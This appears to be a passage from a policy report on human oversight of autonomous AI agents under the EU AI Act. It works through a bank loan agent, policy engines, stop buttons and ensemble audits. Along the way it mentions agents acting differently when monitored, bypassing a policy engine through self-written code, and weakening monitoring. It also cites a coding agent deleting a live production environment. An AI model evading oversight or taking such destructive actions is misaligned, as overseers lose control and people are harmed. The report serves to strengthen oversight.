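The agent then works within the agenda, and people inspect the results and revise the agenda. Suppose officers review the first month's cases and find that the agent refuses freelancers after one month without income. Each refusal seemed defensible alone, but together they show that the agenda was too vague. The officers add to the agenda that the agent should look at twelve months of income, and they check in the next review whether its decisions have changed.

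This approach supplements live intervention, since the triggers determine when a person steps in. It also requires software in which the agenda can express reasons and exceptions, people can compare the agent's record with the agenda, and revisions take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet these conditions in any demanding sense. If a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight, they would postpone its use until it meets them.

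Their account of responsibility also covers only one person who supervises one or more agents, and they expressly leave out institutions that act as the supervisor. In a bank, the compliance department might write the agenda, credit officers might handle the triggers, and managers might decide how many officers to employ. The method could still work there, but the theory does not yet settle who must answer for a bad agenda.

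Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could turn the exercise into "oversight theatre", with a well-kept agenda that changes nothing. They leave open whether writing an agenda might substantially modify the system and so make the bank its provider under Article 25. A software company could reduce that legal risk for the bank by specifying in its initial assessment which parts of the agenda customers may change.

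### Rules on the agent's sequence of actions

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes enforcing policies through a separate program, the policy engine, which examines each action before the agent carries it out. Ordinary access permissions determine whether an agent may read a database or send an email at all, whereas the engine can also consider what the agent has already done. Reading confidential data and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending an email after reading the data may leak the data.

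Each rule in the engine takes as input the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action and relevant facts about the organisation's other agents. It returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs always give the same number, so an auditor can reproduce the decision. The engine then allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent, for instance by pausing it until a person approves.

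In the translator's case, the loan agent fetches the statement, makes the table, calculates the score and proposes to send a refusal. One of the paper's example rules requires human approval before a high-risk agent takes any external action. The engine finds no approval among the earlier steps, so it holds the letter. An officer who sees the statement next to the table can spot that €4,200 has become €4.20. The bank could add a rule that forbids scoring until another program has compared the table with the deposits in the statement, which might catch the mistake before it reaches an officer.

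The engine combines the rules' results into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

Here *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the numbers that the individual rules return. If five rules each return 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. A bank that pauses actions scoring above 0.3 would hold this application even though each rule returned only 0.1. The formula treats the rules as independent, so it overstates the risk if the same missing payslip triggers all five. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that large sets of rules may block too much, and recommend first testing new rules without enforcing them.

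The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which developed the engine used as an example. The engine's numbers are so far only indicators of severity, because there is not enough data to turn them into reliable probabilities. An agent that can write and run its own code might bypass the engine, so the loan agent should not have that ability.

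### Whether this counts as oversight during use

Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". Both proposals depend on whether setting limits beforehand and then approving only selected actions meets this requirement.

The European Commission notes in its summary that the oversight measures covered by Article 14(3) include built-in safeguards, which supports the view that the existing duties fit autonomous systems. Nannini and colleagues infer from the words "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) that, outside biometric identification, approval in advance is necessary only where the remaining risk requires it.

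Baum and colleagues match their approach to the abilities in Article 14(4). Readable records help people understand and monitor the system, a clearly expressed agenda helps them interpret its output, and revisions and triggers help them override or stop it. The match is weakest for overriding, because revising the agenda may improve later decisions but does not reverse a refusal already made. They also match nothing to point (b), on automation bias, although an officer who approves selected refusals is exposed to it.

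The main argument against this view is that Article 14(1) calls for oversight by natural persons, while a limit may keep working after the person who wrote it has moved to another job. Nannini and colleagues themselves insist that providing for oversight at the design stage is not enough. Baum and colleagues would reply that writing the agenda happens during the period of use, because each task begins with instructions. That reply is convincing for a research leader who instructs an assistant every morning, but less so for a bank that applies one agenda to 100,000 applications.

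A second difficulty is that rules catch only the problems someone has thought of. Under Article 14(4), people should be able to detect unexpected performance, but an officer will not notice a refusal that no rule selected for review. Having officers approve more cases is not a complete remedy, because they may stop paying attention. Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

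Limits set in advance would therefore probably not satisfy Article 14 on their own, but holding every refusal for review by trained officers and sampling the approvals probably would. If the engine held only some refusals, the bank would need evidence that the others were sound. Suppose 8,500 refusals a year went out without prior review, and officers later checked a random 300 of them and found no mistakes. As with the 300 error-free test cases earlier, the true error rate could still be nearly 1%, which would mean about 85 people wrongly refused each year. The rate could be higher still if the officers failed to recognise some wrongful refusals.

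## The case that the duties assume control people do not have

Even with limits set in advance, someone has to notice when a limit was wrong and step in. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that people can reliably do this with autonomous agents. They accept that the Act applies to agents but think its framework suits conventional AI much better.

Critics argue that meaningful oversight requires people to monitor an agent in real time and override it where necessary. They say the abilities listed in Article 14(4) rest on the naive assumptions that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions. If either assumption is false, the provider of a bank's loan agent could supply every screen and button the article requires without giving the bank control.

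Oversight also costs money and takes away some of the autonomy that makes an agent worth buying, so a bank will always have a motive to cut back on oversight.

### Speed and scale

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, especially if several agents interact. Suppose the loan agent decides 100,000 applications a year, or 400 on each of 250 working days, and takes 20 steps per application. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each step would need about 22 hours to review one day's work.

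But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. It does not require anyone to watch every step, and its general rules do not contain the phrase "real time". If the agent refuses 9% of applicants, as in the earlier test example, officers would have 36 refusals a day to review. At 15 minutes each, two officers could manage the nine hours of work. The agent's speed matters little, because the bank can hold each letter until an officer releases it.

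Speed is a more serious problem where delay defeats the system's purpose. The draft oversight standard has a separate heading for this case. Scale also makes gradual changes hard to see, because an agent may slowly adopt a bad strategy while each of its decisions still looks reasonable. Officers would need statistics on all the loan agent's decisions to notice that it was becoming stricter with self-employed people, and more time for each case would not help much.

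### Following what the agent does

The paper also claims that people understand too little about how agents reach decisions. Many performance measures capture only what a system produced. A model's explanation may not match the reasoning that shaped its behaviour, so an officer who reads the loan agent's stated reason for a refusal cannot be sure that it is the real one. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research suggesting that agents may behave differently when they expect monitoring.

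This would not have mattered in the translator's case, because anyone who compared the bank statement with the income table could have seen the mistake. Whether people can catch such errors depends mostly on the screen, which the provider designs.

A harder case arises when the agent reads everything correctly and refuses a freelancer, giving irregular income as the reason. The officer cannot check against any document whether that was why the agent refused. The provider could add a function that reruns the case with the same yearly income spread evenly over twelve months. It would do this several times because the agent's answers may vary. If most of the reruns ended in approval, irregularity probably did matter. The officer would learn how the agent behaves, though not how it reasons. That is arguably enough for Article 14(4), which requires overseers to understand the system's relevant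 capacities and limits and interpret its output, not to know how the model works internally.

For some tasks, even a full record of the agent's steps would not help an overseer judge its decisions. One of the paper's examples is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. No single decision is clearly correct, so the overseer may have no firm basis for calling one an error. Credit decisions are easier to judge because the bank sees whether borrowers repay, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

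### Stopping and reversing

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual emergency tools will work on agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to specify those events beforehand. A rollback returns the system to a safe state, which may be impossible after an irreversible action.

The paper describes an experiment that shows how hard it is to specify which events should trigger a shutdown. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in an office. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Newer models would probably run the business better, but few people writing a list of shutdown events would have thought to include a model proposing to make deliveries in person.

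This is a good argument against relying on automatic kill switches alone. But Article 14(4)(e) calls for a stop button or similar procedure that a *person* can use. An officer can press it for a reason nobody foresaw, as long as they notice the problem in time.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) criticises the article for treating a halt as straightforward, because an agent may place orders or carry out transactions that nobody can undo. The loan agent does some of this too.

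| Action | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|
| Calculate a score | Yes, it can discard the score and start again |
| Request a credit report | Perhaps not fully, because the request may stay on the applicant's record |
| Send a refusal | It can approve the loan later, but the applicant may already have taken a more expensive one |
| Conclude a loan contract | Not normally without the applicant's agreement |
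| Pay out the loan | It can ask for the money back, but the applicant may have spent it |

The loan agent does have a safe state because its most harmful actions come at the end. Until then, the application is open and the bank has sent and paid nothing. The bank can hold every refusal and payment until an officer approves it. Once refusal letters have gone out, pressing a stop button protects only later applicants. If the agent sent refusals without review and a fault went unnoticed for five working days, about 180 people would have received a refusal. The bank would have to find the affected cases and reopen them.

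This solution works less well for agents that can do serious damage at almost any step. Gardhouse and Oueslati attribute a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon's cloud service in December 2025 to a coding agent that deleted a live production environment. An agent with such wide access has no obvious last step at which a person could hold its work, so the company has to restrict what the agent can access.

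### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. A fast halt therefore seems feasible, at least on computers the company controls, though the 35-second figure is OpenAI's own and not a finding by an authority under the Act.

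The 35 seconds begin with the order to halt, so they do not include the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide to act. If the loan agent were clearing a backlog at ten letters a second, it could send another 350 before it stopped. Halting the language model would not undo anything already done, and it might leave a separate payment program running.

People usually rely on monitoring to notice a problem. If an agent could weaken that monitoring, they might not know to press the stop button, even if it worked. A bank can reduce this risk by denying the loan agent permission to change its logs, its alerts or the program that holds refusals.

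### Who has to make oversight work

Gardhouse and colleagues also object to how the Act divides oversight duties between provider and deployer. They argue that the deployer does not have to implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. On their reading, the duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and the duty to monitor requires the deployer only to observe passively and to suspend use if risks arise. This worries them because the deployer decides which tools and permissions an agent has.

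Deployers are probably required to implement the oversight measures that the provider indicates. Article 26(1) requires them to follow the instructions for use, and Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense if implementing the measures is optional.

The objection is more convincing when the instructions are vague. If they only require the bank to "ensure appropriate supervision", the bank has little to implement beyond its general duty to assign competent staff. The provider has some incentive to write vague instructions, because strict ones make its product more expensive to use.

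Even a careful provider may lack the information it needs. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the provider depends on the supplier of the underlying model to explain the model's behaviour, and they consider the Act's disclosure rules too general for this. Suppliers of other tools often fall outside the Act's main roles, so the provider has to rely on contracts. They call this a "many-hands problem", in which no company sees the whole risk. The translator's case was a small example. The bank knew which number format its customers' statements used, and the software company knew which formats it had tested, but nobody compared the two.

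The Future Society, a non-profit organisation where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, wants model providers to carry much of the burden. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the organisation's research, Staes-Polet argues that these providers have a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise. They would map risks in general terms, and system providers and deployers would deal with increasingly specific ones. This would help with faults in the model, but it would not have helped the translator much, because a model's developer cannot foresee every document that a bank's customers will upload.

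### What the critics want changed

Gardhouse and Oueslati do not ask for the repeal of Article 14. They want the Commission to make sure that the harmonised standards deal with agents explicitly, ideally before the high-risk duties begin, and they give priority to these questions:

- how people can meet the oversight duties when the system is an autonomous agent;
- how to manage personal data that an agent collects continuously in changing contexts;
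- how to apply accuracy, consistency and robustness to open-ended tasks that have no clear right answer.

Gardhouse and colleagues also want the AI Office to advise developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whose duties already apply. The Office should explain which uses of their models in agents these developers have to foresee, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who must deal with harm that arises between agents when no single output is harmful. The current code of practice for these developers lists loss of control as a risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it on how to oversee agents and nothing on model-level emergency stops.

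The critics mostly ask for instructions on how to comply, which suggests they think compliance is possible for at least some agents. They also complain that the Act frames oversight mainly as human attention and neglects technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. The complaint about logging is unfair, since Article 12 requires it. They have a better point about anomaly detection, because Article 14(4) requires that people be able to detect anomalies but does not expressly require software that looks for them.

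The Commission's own advisers share some of these concerns. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. It argues that traditional guard rails "no longer suffice". Lower-risk applications may progress faster, but high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.

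The advisers thus treat autonomy and irreversibility as reasons for more human oversight, and they want the EU to enforce the Act effectively and not weaken it. Their advice gives little support to the view that human oversight is futile, but it does suggest that the Act should have a broader scope. The news agent is highly autonomous, and a false story is hard to take back once others have repeated it, yet Article 14 does not apply. The Commission could take some account of this without a new law, because Article 7(2) already requires it to consider autonomy and reversibility when it adds uses to Annex III.

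### Whether the difficulty is a fault in the law

A defender of the Act can accept most of the critics' observations and still reject their conclusion. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act makes effective oversight a condition for selling a high-risk system and does not assume that every agent can meet it. If so, the difficulty of complying may show that the law is working. The commercial objection is also much weaker, since the Act does not guarantee that full autonomy will be profitable.

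The loan agent can probably meet the condition with a few officers and some hours' delay. But the reply depends on someone keeping unsuitable agents off the market. The loan agent's provider assesses its own system, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) let it argue that weak oversight is enough. An agent that nobody really controls could therefore go on sale with complete paperwork, and an authority might intervene only after it had harmed people.

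Keeping an agent off the market can also do harm. Annex III covers systems that dispatch emergency services. Suppose an autonomous agent got ambulances to patients two minutes sooner on average than human dispatchers, but waiting for a person's approval used up those two minutes. The argument for prior approval is strong, because nobody could undo a wrong dispatch for the patient left waiting. But if an authority required prior approval, some patients might die whom the faster system would have saved. Article 14(3) ties oversight to the context of use, which might justify letting the agent act while a dispatcher watches and can take over at any time. That would satisfy the article only if the dispatcher could spot a bad decision in time to send another ambulance.

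## The case for automated checking, and how ensemble audits work

A third view of oversight holds that machines should do most of the checking and people should examine the cases the machines flag, because people cannot review every output. A dispatcher watching an agent send out ambulances, for example, may have only a few seconds for each decision.

The case for automated checking of the loan agent is weaker for refusals than for approvals, because two officers can review the refusals. Reviewing all 400 of the agent's daily decisions at the same pace would take 100 hours, and a bank that employed 13 officers to do this would save little by using an agent. In practice, the bank would review only a sample of the approvals, and most of the wrong ones would go through. The news agent's publisher has a similar problem if the agent writes thousands of summaries a day. An automated checker could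 compare each summary with its sources.

The Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society at George Mason University argues for "AI auditors" partly because AI can rapidly analyse outputs across millions of data points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, though they worry about its consequences. As models improve, people find it harder to spot the models' mistakes and may defer more to AI oversight.

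Automated checking can also be cheap and fast. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five AI models looked for faults in the tasks that developers use to test agents. Together they found 20 of 24 known faults, while the best single model found 13. Checking 50 tasks with all five models cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

### What an ensemble audit is

In this report, "ensemble audit" means a check in which several AI models or other automated checkers examine the same output and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. The term does not appear to have a settled meaning in the research literature, and the Act does not use it. Researchers study similar arrangements under names such as panel, jury and quorum.

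The closest use of the term is in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026), which trains several models that are about equally accurate but disagree on some cases. The system sends a case to a human expert if the models' combined prediction is a close call or if small changes to the input shift it. In the paper's experiments, auditing with an ensemble let far fewer errors through than auditing with a single model, and it sent only moderately more cases to experts. These models check their own combined prediction, whereas the loan agent's checkers would examine another system's decisions.

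An audit of the loan agent could run as follows.

1. The bank selects the checkers, for example two language models from different developers and a conventional program that recalculates incomes.
2. It gives each checker the evidence: the original bank statements, the credit report, the lending policy and the agent's decision.
3. Each checker returns its own verdict, "pass" or "flag", without seeing the others.
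4. A rule that the bank fixed beforehand combines the verdicts. Under a majority rule, two flags out of three count as a flag. Under an any-flag rule, one is enough.
5. The system holds the flagged decisions until an officer has reviewed them.
6. The bank regularly tests the whole audit on cases whose correct answer it knows.

A checker's verdict can depend on which evidence it is given. In the translator's case, a checker given only the agent's income table would have approved the refusal, because the low score followed correctly from an income of €4.20. The models must also reach their verdicts separately, because a model that reads another's confident answer may simply repeat it, in which case the second verdict adds almost nothing.

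The combining rule determines which disputes reach a person. If one checker flags a refusal and two pass it, the any-flag rule sends the case to an officer, but the majority rule lets the refusal letter go out and discards the disagreement, which is useful information. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) compares ways of finding doubtful outputs from AI agents. Disagreement between two models of different lineage scored 0.70 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, and it took almost no resources to measure.

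Testing against known answers is the most laborious step. To rule out that the checkers miss 1% of errors, the bank needs 300 decisions it knows to be wrong, and the checkers must catch all of them. If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, people would have to reassess about 15,000 to find 300 wrong ones. The bank could plant errors instead, but these may be easier to catch than the agent's real ones.

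Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two models to judge a statement and its opposite separately. If both models accept that an applicant earns more than €3,000 a month, and both also accept that the applicant earns €3,000 or less, they must share an error, whatever the true income is. The method gives only a minimum for shared error, because it cannot detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

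### A record for each claim

A log entry stating that two of three checkers passed a refusal is of little use to an investigator. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format, also called Pramana, for recording the evidence behind each claim an agent makes. In classical Indian philosophy, the term means a means of valid knowledge. The format distinguishes four types of claim, illustrated here for the loan agent.

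| Type | Invented claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The applicant earns €4,200 a month | Fetch the bank statement and compare the figures |
| Inference | Under the bank's rule, this income supports a €10,000 loan | Apply the rule again to the recorded facts |
| Analogy | The application closely resembles one the bank approved in May | Recalculate the similarity |
| Citation | The lending policy requires officers to consider twelve months of income | Fetch the policy and look for the quoted passage |

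Each check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The record lists the source and its digital fingerprint, the time, and who made the claim.

Checking measurements and citations involves no AI, so anyone who repeats the check on the same source gets the same result. An inference is just as repeatable if ordinary software applies the rule. If a language model applies it, the auditor can rerun the step and compare the answers, but they may differ.

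These records show which facts and rules the agent relied on and whether those match the sources. Kadaboina does not claim that they show whether an applicant is creditworthy. The format cannot prevent someone from fabricating a source, and Kadaboina treats its legal sufficiency as an open question. The evidence for the format so far consists of software tests and a formal check of its logic. It has not yet been tried in a regulated field such as lending.

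Pramana would have made the translator's case easier to investigate, because the record would have linked the income of €4.20 to a statement that read "4.200,00". It might not have prevented the refusal, because the program that compared the figures would have returned "verified" if it had parsed the full stop as the agent did.

### An example with 10,000 loan decisions

Suppose the loan agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Each of three checkers misses 10% of the wrong decisions and flags 5% of the right ones. One checker alone would miss 20 wrong decisions and raise 490 false alarms.

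Even this would be a large improvement on random sampling. Officers would find 180 wrong decisions among the 670 flagged cases, compared with about 13 on average among 670 decisions picked at random. The comparison assumes that officers judge every case correctly, as Banerjee and colleagues assume of their experts.

Suppose the bank uses all three checkers and their errors are independent, so that one checker's mistake on a case does not make another's more likely. The majority rule misses a wrong decision if at least two checkers miss it. This happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, so about 6 of the 200 wrong decisions are missed. By the same calculation, two or more checkers flag 0.725% of the right decisions, producing 71 false alarms.

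The any-flag rule misses a wrong decision only if all three checkers miss it. The probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so on average the rule misses 0.2 of the 200 wrong decisions. But it raises a false alarm whenever any checker does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and leads to about 1,400 false alarms.

The table also includes a rule that requires all three checkers to flag a decision. The last two columns show what happens if the checkers share a single verdict half the time.

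| Rule | Missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 490 | 20 | 490 |
| Majority | 6 | 71 | 13 | 281 |
| Any flag | 0.2 | 1,400 | 10 | 944 |
| All three must flag | 54 | 1 | 37 | 246 |

If errors are independent, officers review about 265 cases under the majority rule, which takes 66 hours at 15 minutes per case. Under the any-flag rule, they review about 1,600 cases, which takes 400 hours, and only one in eight of those cases is wrong. A bank might accept the extra work for refusals, where a missed error harms an applicant immediately, and use the majority rule for approvals.

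A small pilot by Kadaboina shows the same trade-off in practice. Three Anthropic models reviewed 100 short programs with planted faults and 100 without them.

| Rule | Faulty programs caught | Sound programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three must flag | 88% | 10% |
| Majority | 98% | 27% |
| Any flag | 99% | 54% |

False alarms were far more common than in the loan example, though some of the "sound" programs had real defects that the original tests had missed. Kadaboina also used some of the same problems to choose the reviewers' instructions, so the percentages are rough.

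### What shared errors do to the result

The figures for shared verdicts come from a simple model. Let *c* be the portion of cases on which the checkers all give one shared verdict, and *q* the rate at which a single checker misses wrong decisions. On the remaining cases the checkers judge independently. Then:

miss rate = *c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × the independent rate

With *c* = 0.5, the majority rule misses 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028, or 6.4%, of the 200 wrong decisions, which is about 13. The any-flag rule misses 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 5%, which is 10 decisions. The same formula gives the false-alarm rate if *q* is a single checker's false-alarm rate of 5%.

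Sharing verdicts harms the any-flag rule most, raising its misses from 0.2 to 10. Adding more checkers of the same kind would not help much, because the first part of the formula would stay at 5% and the rule would still miss about 10 wrong decisions, however many checkers the bank added. False alarms would also increase. *Augur* (2026), a paper on simulating people's reactions to new policies, describes the extreme case for majority votes, in which a panel of three judges becomes no more reliable than a single judge as the correlation between their errors approaches 1.

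Gorbett and colleagues use two checkers' individual error rates and the correlation between their errors to calculate how often both accept the same false claim. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical, and it equals the portion *c* when both checkers have the same error rate. A bank can therefore estimate *c* from any set of cases with known answers.

With three or more checkers, the bank has to test the complete ensemble, because the correlation between pairs is not enough to predict how many wrong decisions the ensemble will miss. Suppose each checker misses 20 of the 200 wrong decisions and each pair shares 11 of those misses, a correlation of 0.5. All three might miss the same 11 decisions, in which case the any-flag and majority rules both miss 11. But all three might share only 2 misses, with each pair sharing 9 more. The any-flag rule would then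 miss 2 decisions and the majority rule 29, which is more than one checker would miss alone.

### Evidence that separate checkers fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each result. The method's expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases.

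Six of the programs never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

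Knight and Leveson tested one application and concluded that a system that uses voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They did not conclude that voting is useless. Some advocates of the method criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

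Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

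That measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both fail, but not how often they fail on the same case. How often they fail together matters more for a pass-or-flag audit, because two checkers that miss the same wrong decision have both given the same answer, a pass. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) addresses this question. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people.

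The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a standard formula, in which *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For nine judges this gives about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

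Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because people often disagree about such sentences. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a different test with fixed correct answers. If *c* were 0.39 in the loan example, the majority rule would miss about 11 wrong decisions and the any-flag rule about 8. Assuming *c* is one half is therefore slightly pessimistic.

Looking only at correlations between pairs of models can also make an ensemble look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Because no model solved those 17 problems, no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, so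 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

### Checkers that favour similar models

The loan example uses a fixed miss rate of 10%, but a checker may miss more of one system's errors than another's. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. After adjusting for differences in accuracy, they still found that the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

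Shared errors can produce this result without anything like loyalty on the judge's part. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Models may also favour their own work directly. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. A bank should therefore be cautious about using the loan agent's own language model as a checker. If that model treats a month without income as a sign that a freelancer is unreliable, it may well approve refusals made on that basis.

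Similarity between the checkers and the agent could affect the audit much more than correlation between the checkers. Suppose all three checkers resemble the agent's model, and each misses half of the agent's 200 wrong decisions. The majority rule would then miss 100 of them, whether or not the checkers' errors were independent. To discover this, the bank needs examples of mistakes the agent has actually made, because the same checkers might easily catch planted errors such as altered incomes.

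Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued and a bank replaces its checkers with better models, each checker will miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining misses may be common to all of them.

### Different model families

Supporters of ensemble audits can reply that a bank should choose checkers from different model families, and there is some evidence for this. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing answers by agreement among different models beat verification by a single model on all seven benchmarks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it also cites a study in which combining models brought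 less than half the gain expected if the models were independent.

The fact that two models come from different companies is only weak evidence that they make different errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's and Google's. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train their models on the output of other models. *Augur* includes a proof that if several models learn to copy one teacher model's answers, the benefit of having them vote disappears as they copy the teacher more closely.

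Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters are public. They trained simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

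In the loan example, two checkers that each miss 10% of the 200 wrong decisions, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses, would both miss about 8.5 of them. If the bank replaced one with an equally accurate checker from another family, and the correlation fell to 0.26, both would miss about 6.7. But if the new checker missed 15%, both would miss about 8.6. The bank should therefore test combinations on its own cases, choose the one that misses the fewest wrong decisions, and repeat the test whenever a supplier updates a model.

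### Different evidence

Checkers may fail together because they receive the same material. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several models approve actions on computer infrastructure, treats a shared prompt, document collection or model family as a likely cause of correlated failure. If all three loan checkers read the same blurred payslip, they may all misread a 1 as a 7.

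A bank could give one checker the payslip, another the deposits in the applicant's account and a third the employer's confirmation of salary. A misread figure in one document would conflict with the figures in the others. This would probably have helped the translator if one of the sources had used a different number format. But the figures sometimes differ for innocent reasons, such as a bonus or a recent pay rise, so the bank would have more false alarms to review. It would also need a lawful basis under the GDPR to collect the additional data.

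Different evidence about the applicant does not correct a mistake in the instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this point about software, where several models may check a program against the same faulty specification. If the bank's lending policy wrongly treats any month without income as grounds for refusal, every checker that applies the policy correctly will pass the same bad decisions. Someone has to examine the policy and measure the audit against the correct decisions rather than against the policy.

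### Checks that use no AI

Conventional software can check much of the loan agent's work. It can add up the deposits in a bank statement, confirm that the name on a credit report matches the application, and recheck whether a score falls below the cut-off. These checks give the same result each time, and an applicant cannot change the result by hiding an instruction in a document.

Automated checkers can still share errors with the agent or with one another. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment contained no AI, yet they failed together far more often than chance would predict. In the translator's case, a program that compared income with rent might have missed the mistake if it had misread both amounts in the same way. A rule that sent every stated monthly income below €50 to an officer would have caught it.

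Knight and Leveson suggest a more deliberate approach, borrowed from hardware engineering. Designers of critical hardware look for faults that could affect every component and change the design to remove them or make them less likely, rather than relying on luck to make separate designs fail differently. For the loan agent, the bank could list possible causes of shared errors, such as number formats, missing pages and outdated credit reports, and make sure that at least one checker would catch each one.

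Such checks work best on facts and calculations. They could not resolve a case where the agent read a freelancer's income correctly but classed it as too irregular. A program can confirm that the applicant earned nothing in March, but whether that makes the loan unsafe is a matter of judgement. The bank must leave that to an officer, or to models that may assess irregular income the same way the agent does.

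## Whether human overseers catch errors

Leaving a difficult case to an officer helps only if the officer notices when the agent is wrong. The three views of the Act differ mainly on how often officers notice. The calculations for ensemble audits assumed that officers judge every flagged case correctly, but experiments give little support for that assumption.

### Overseers of biased recommendations

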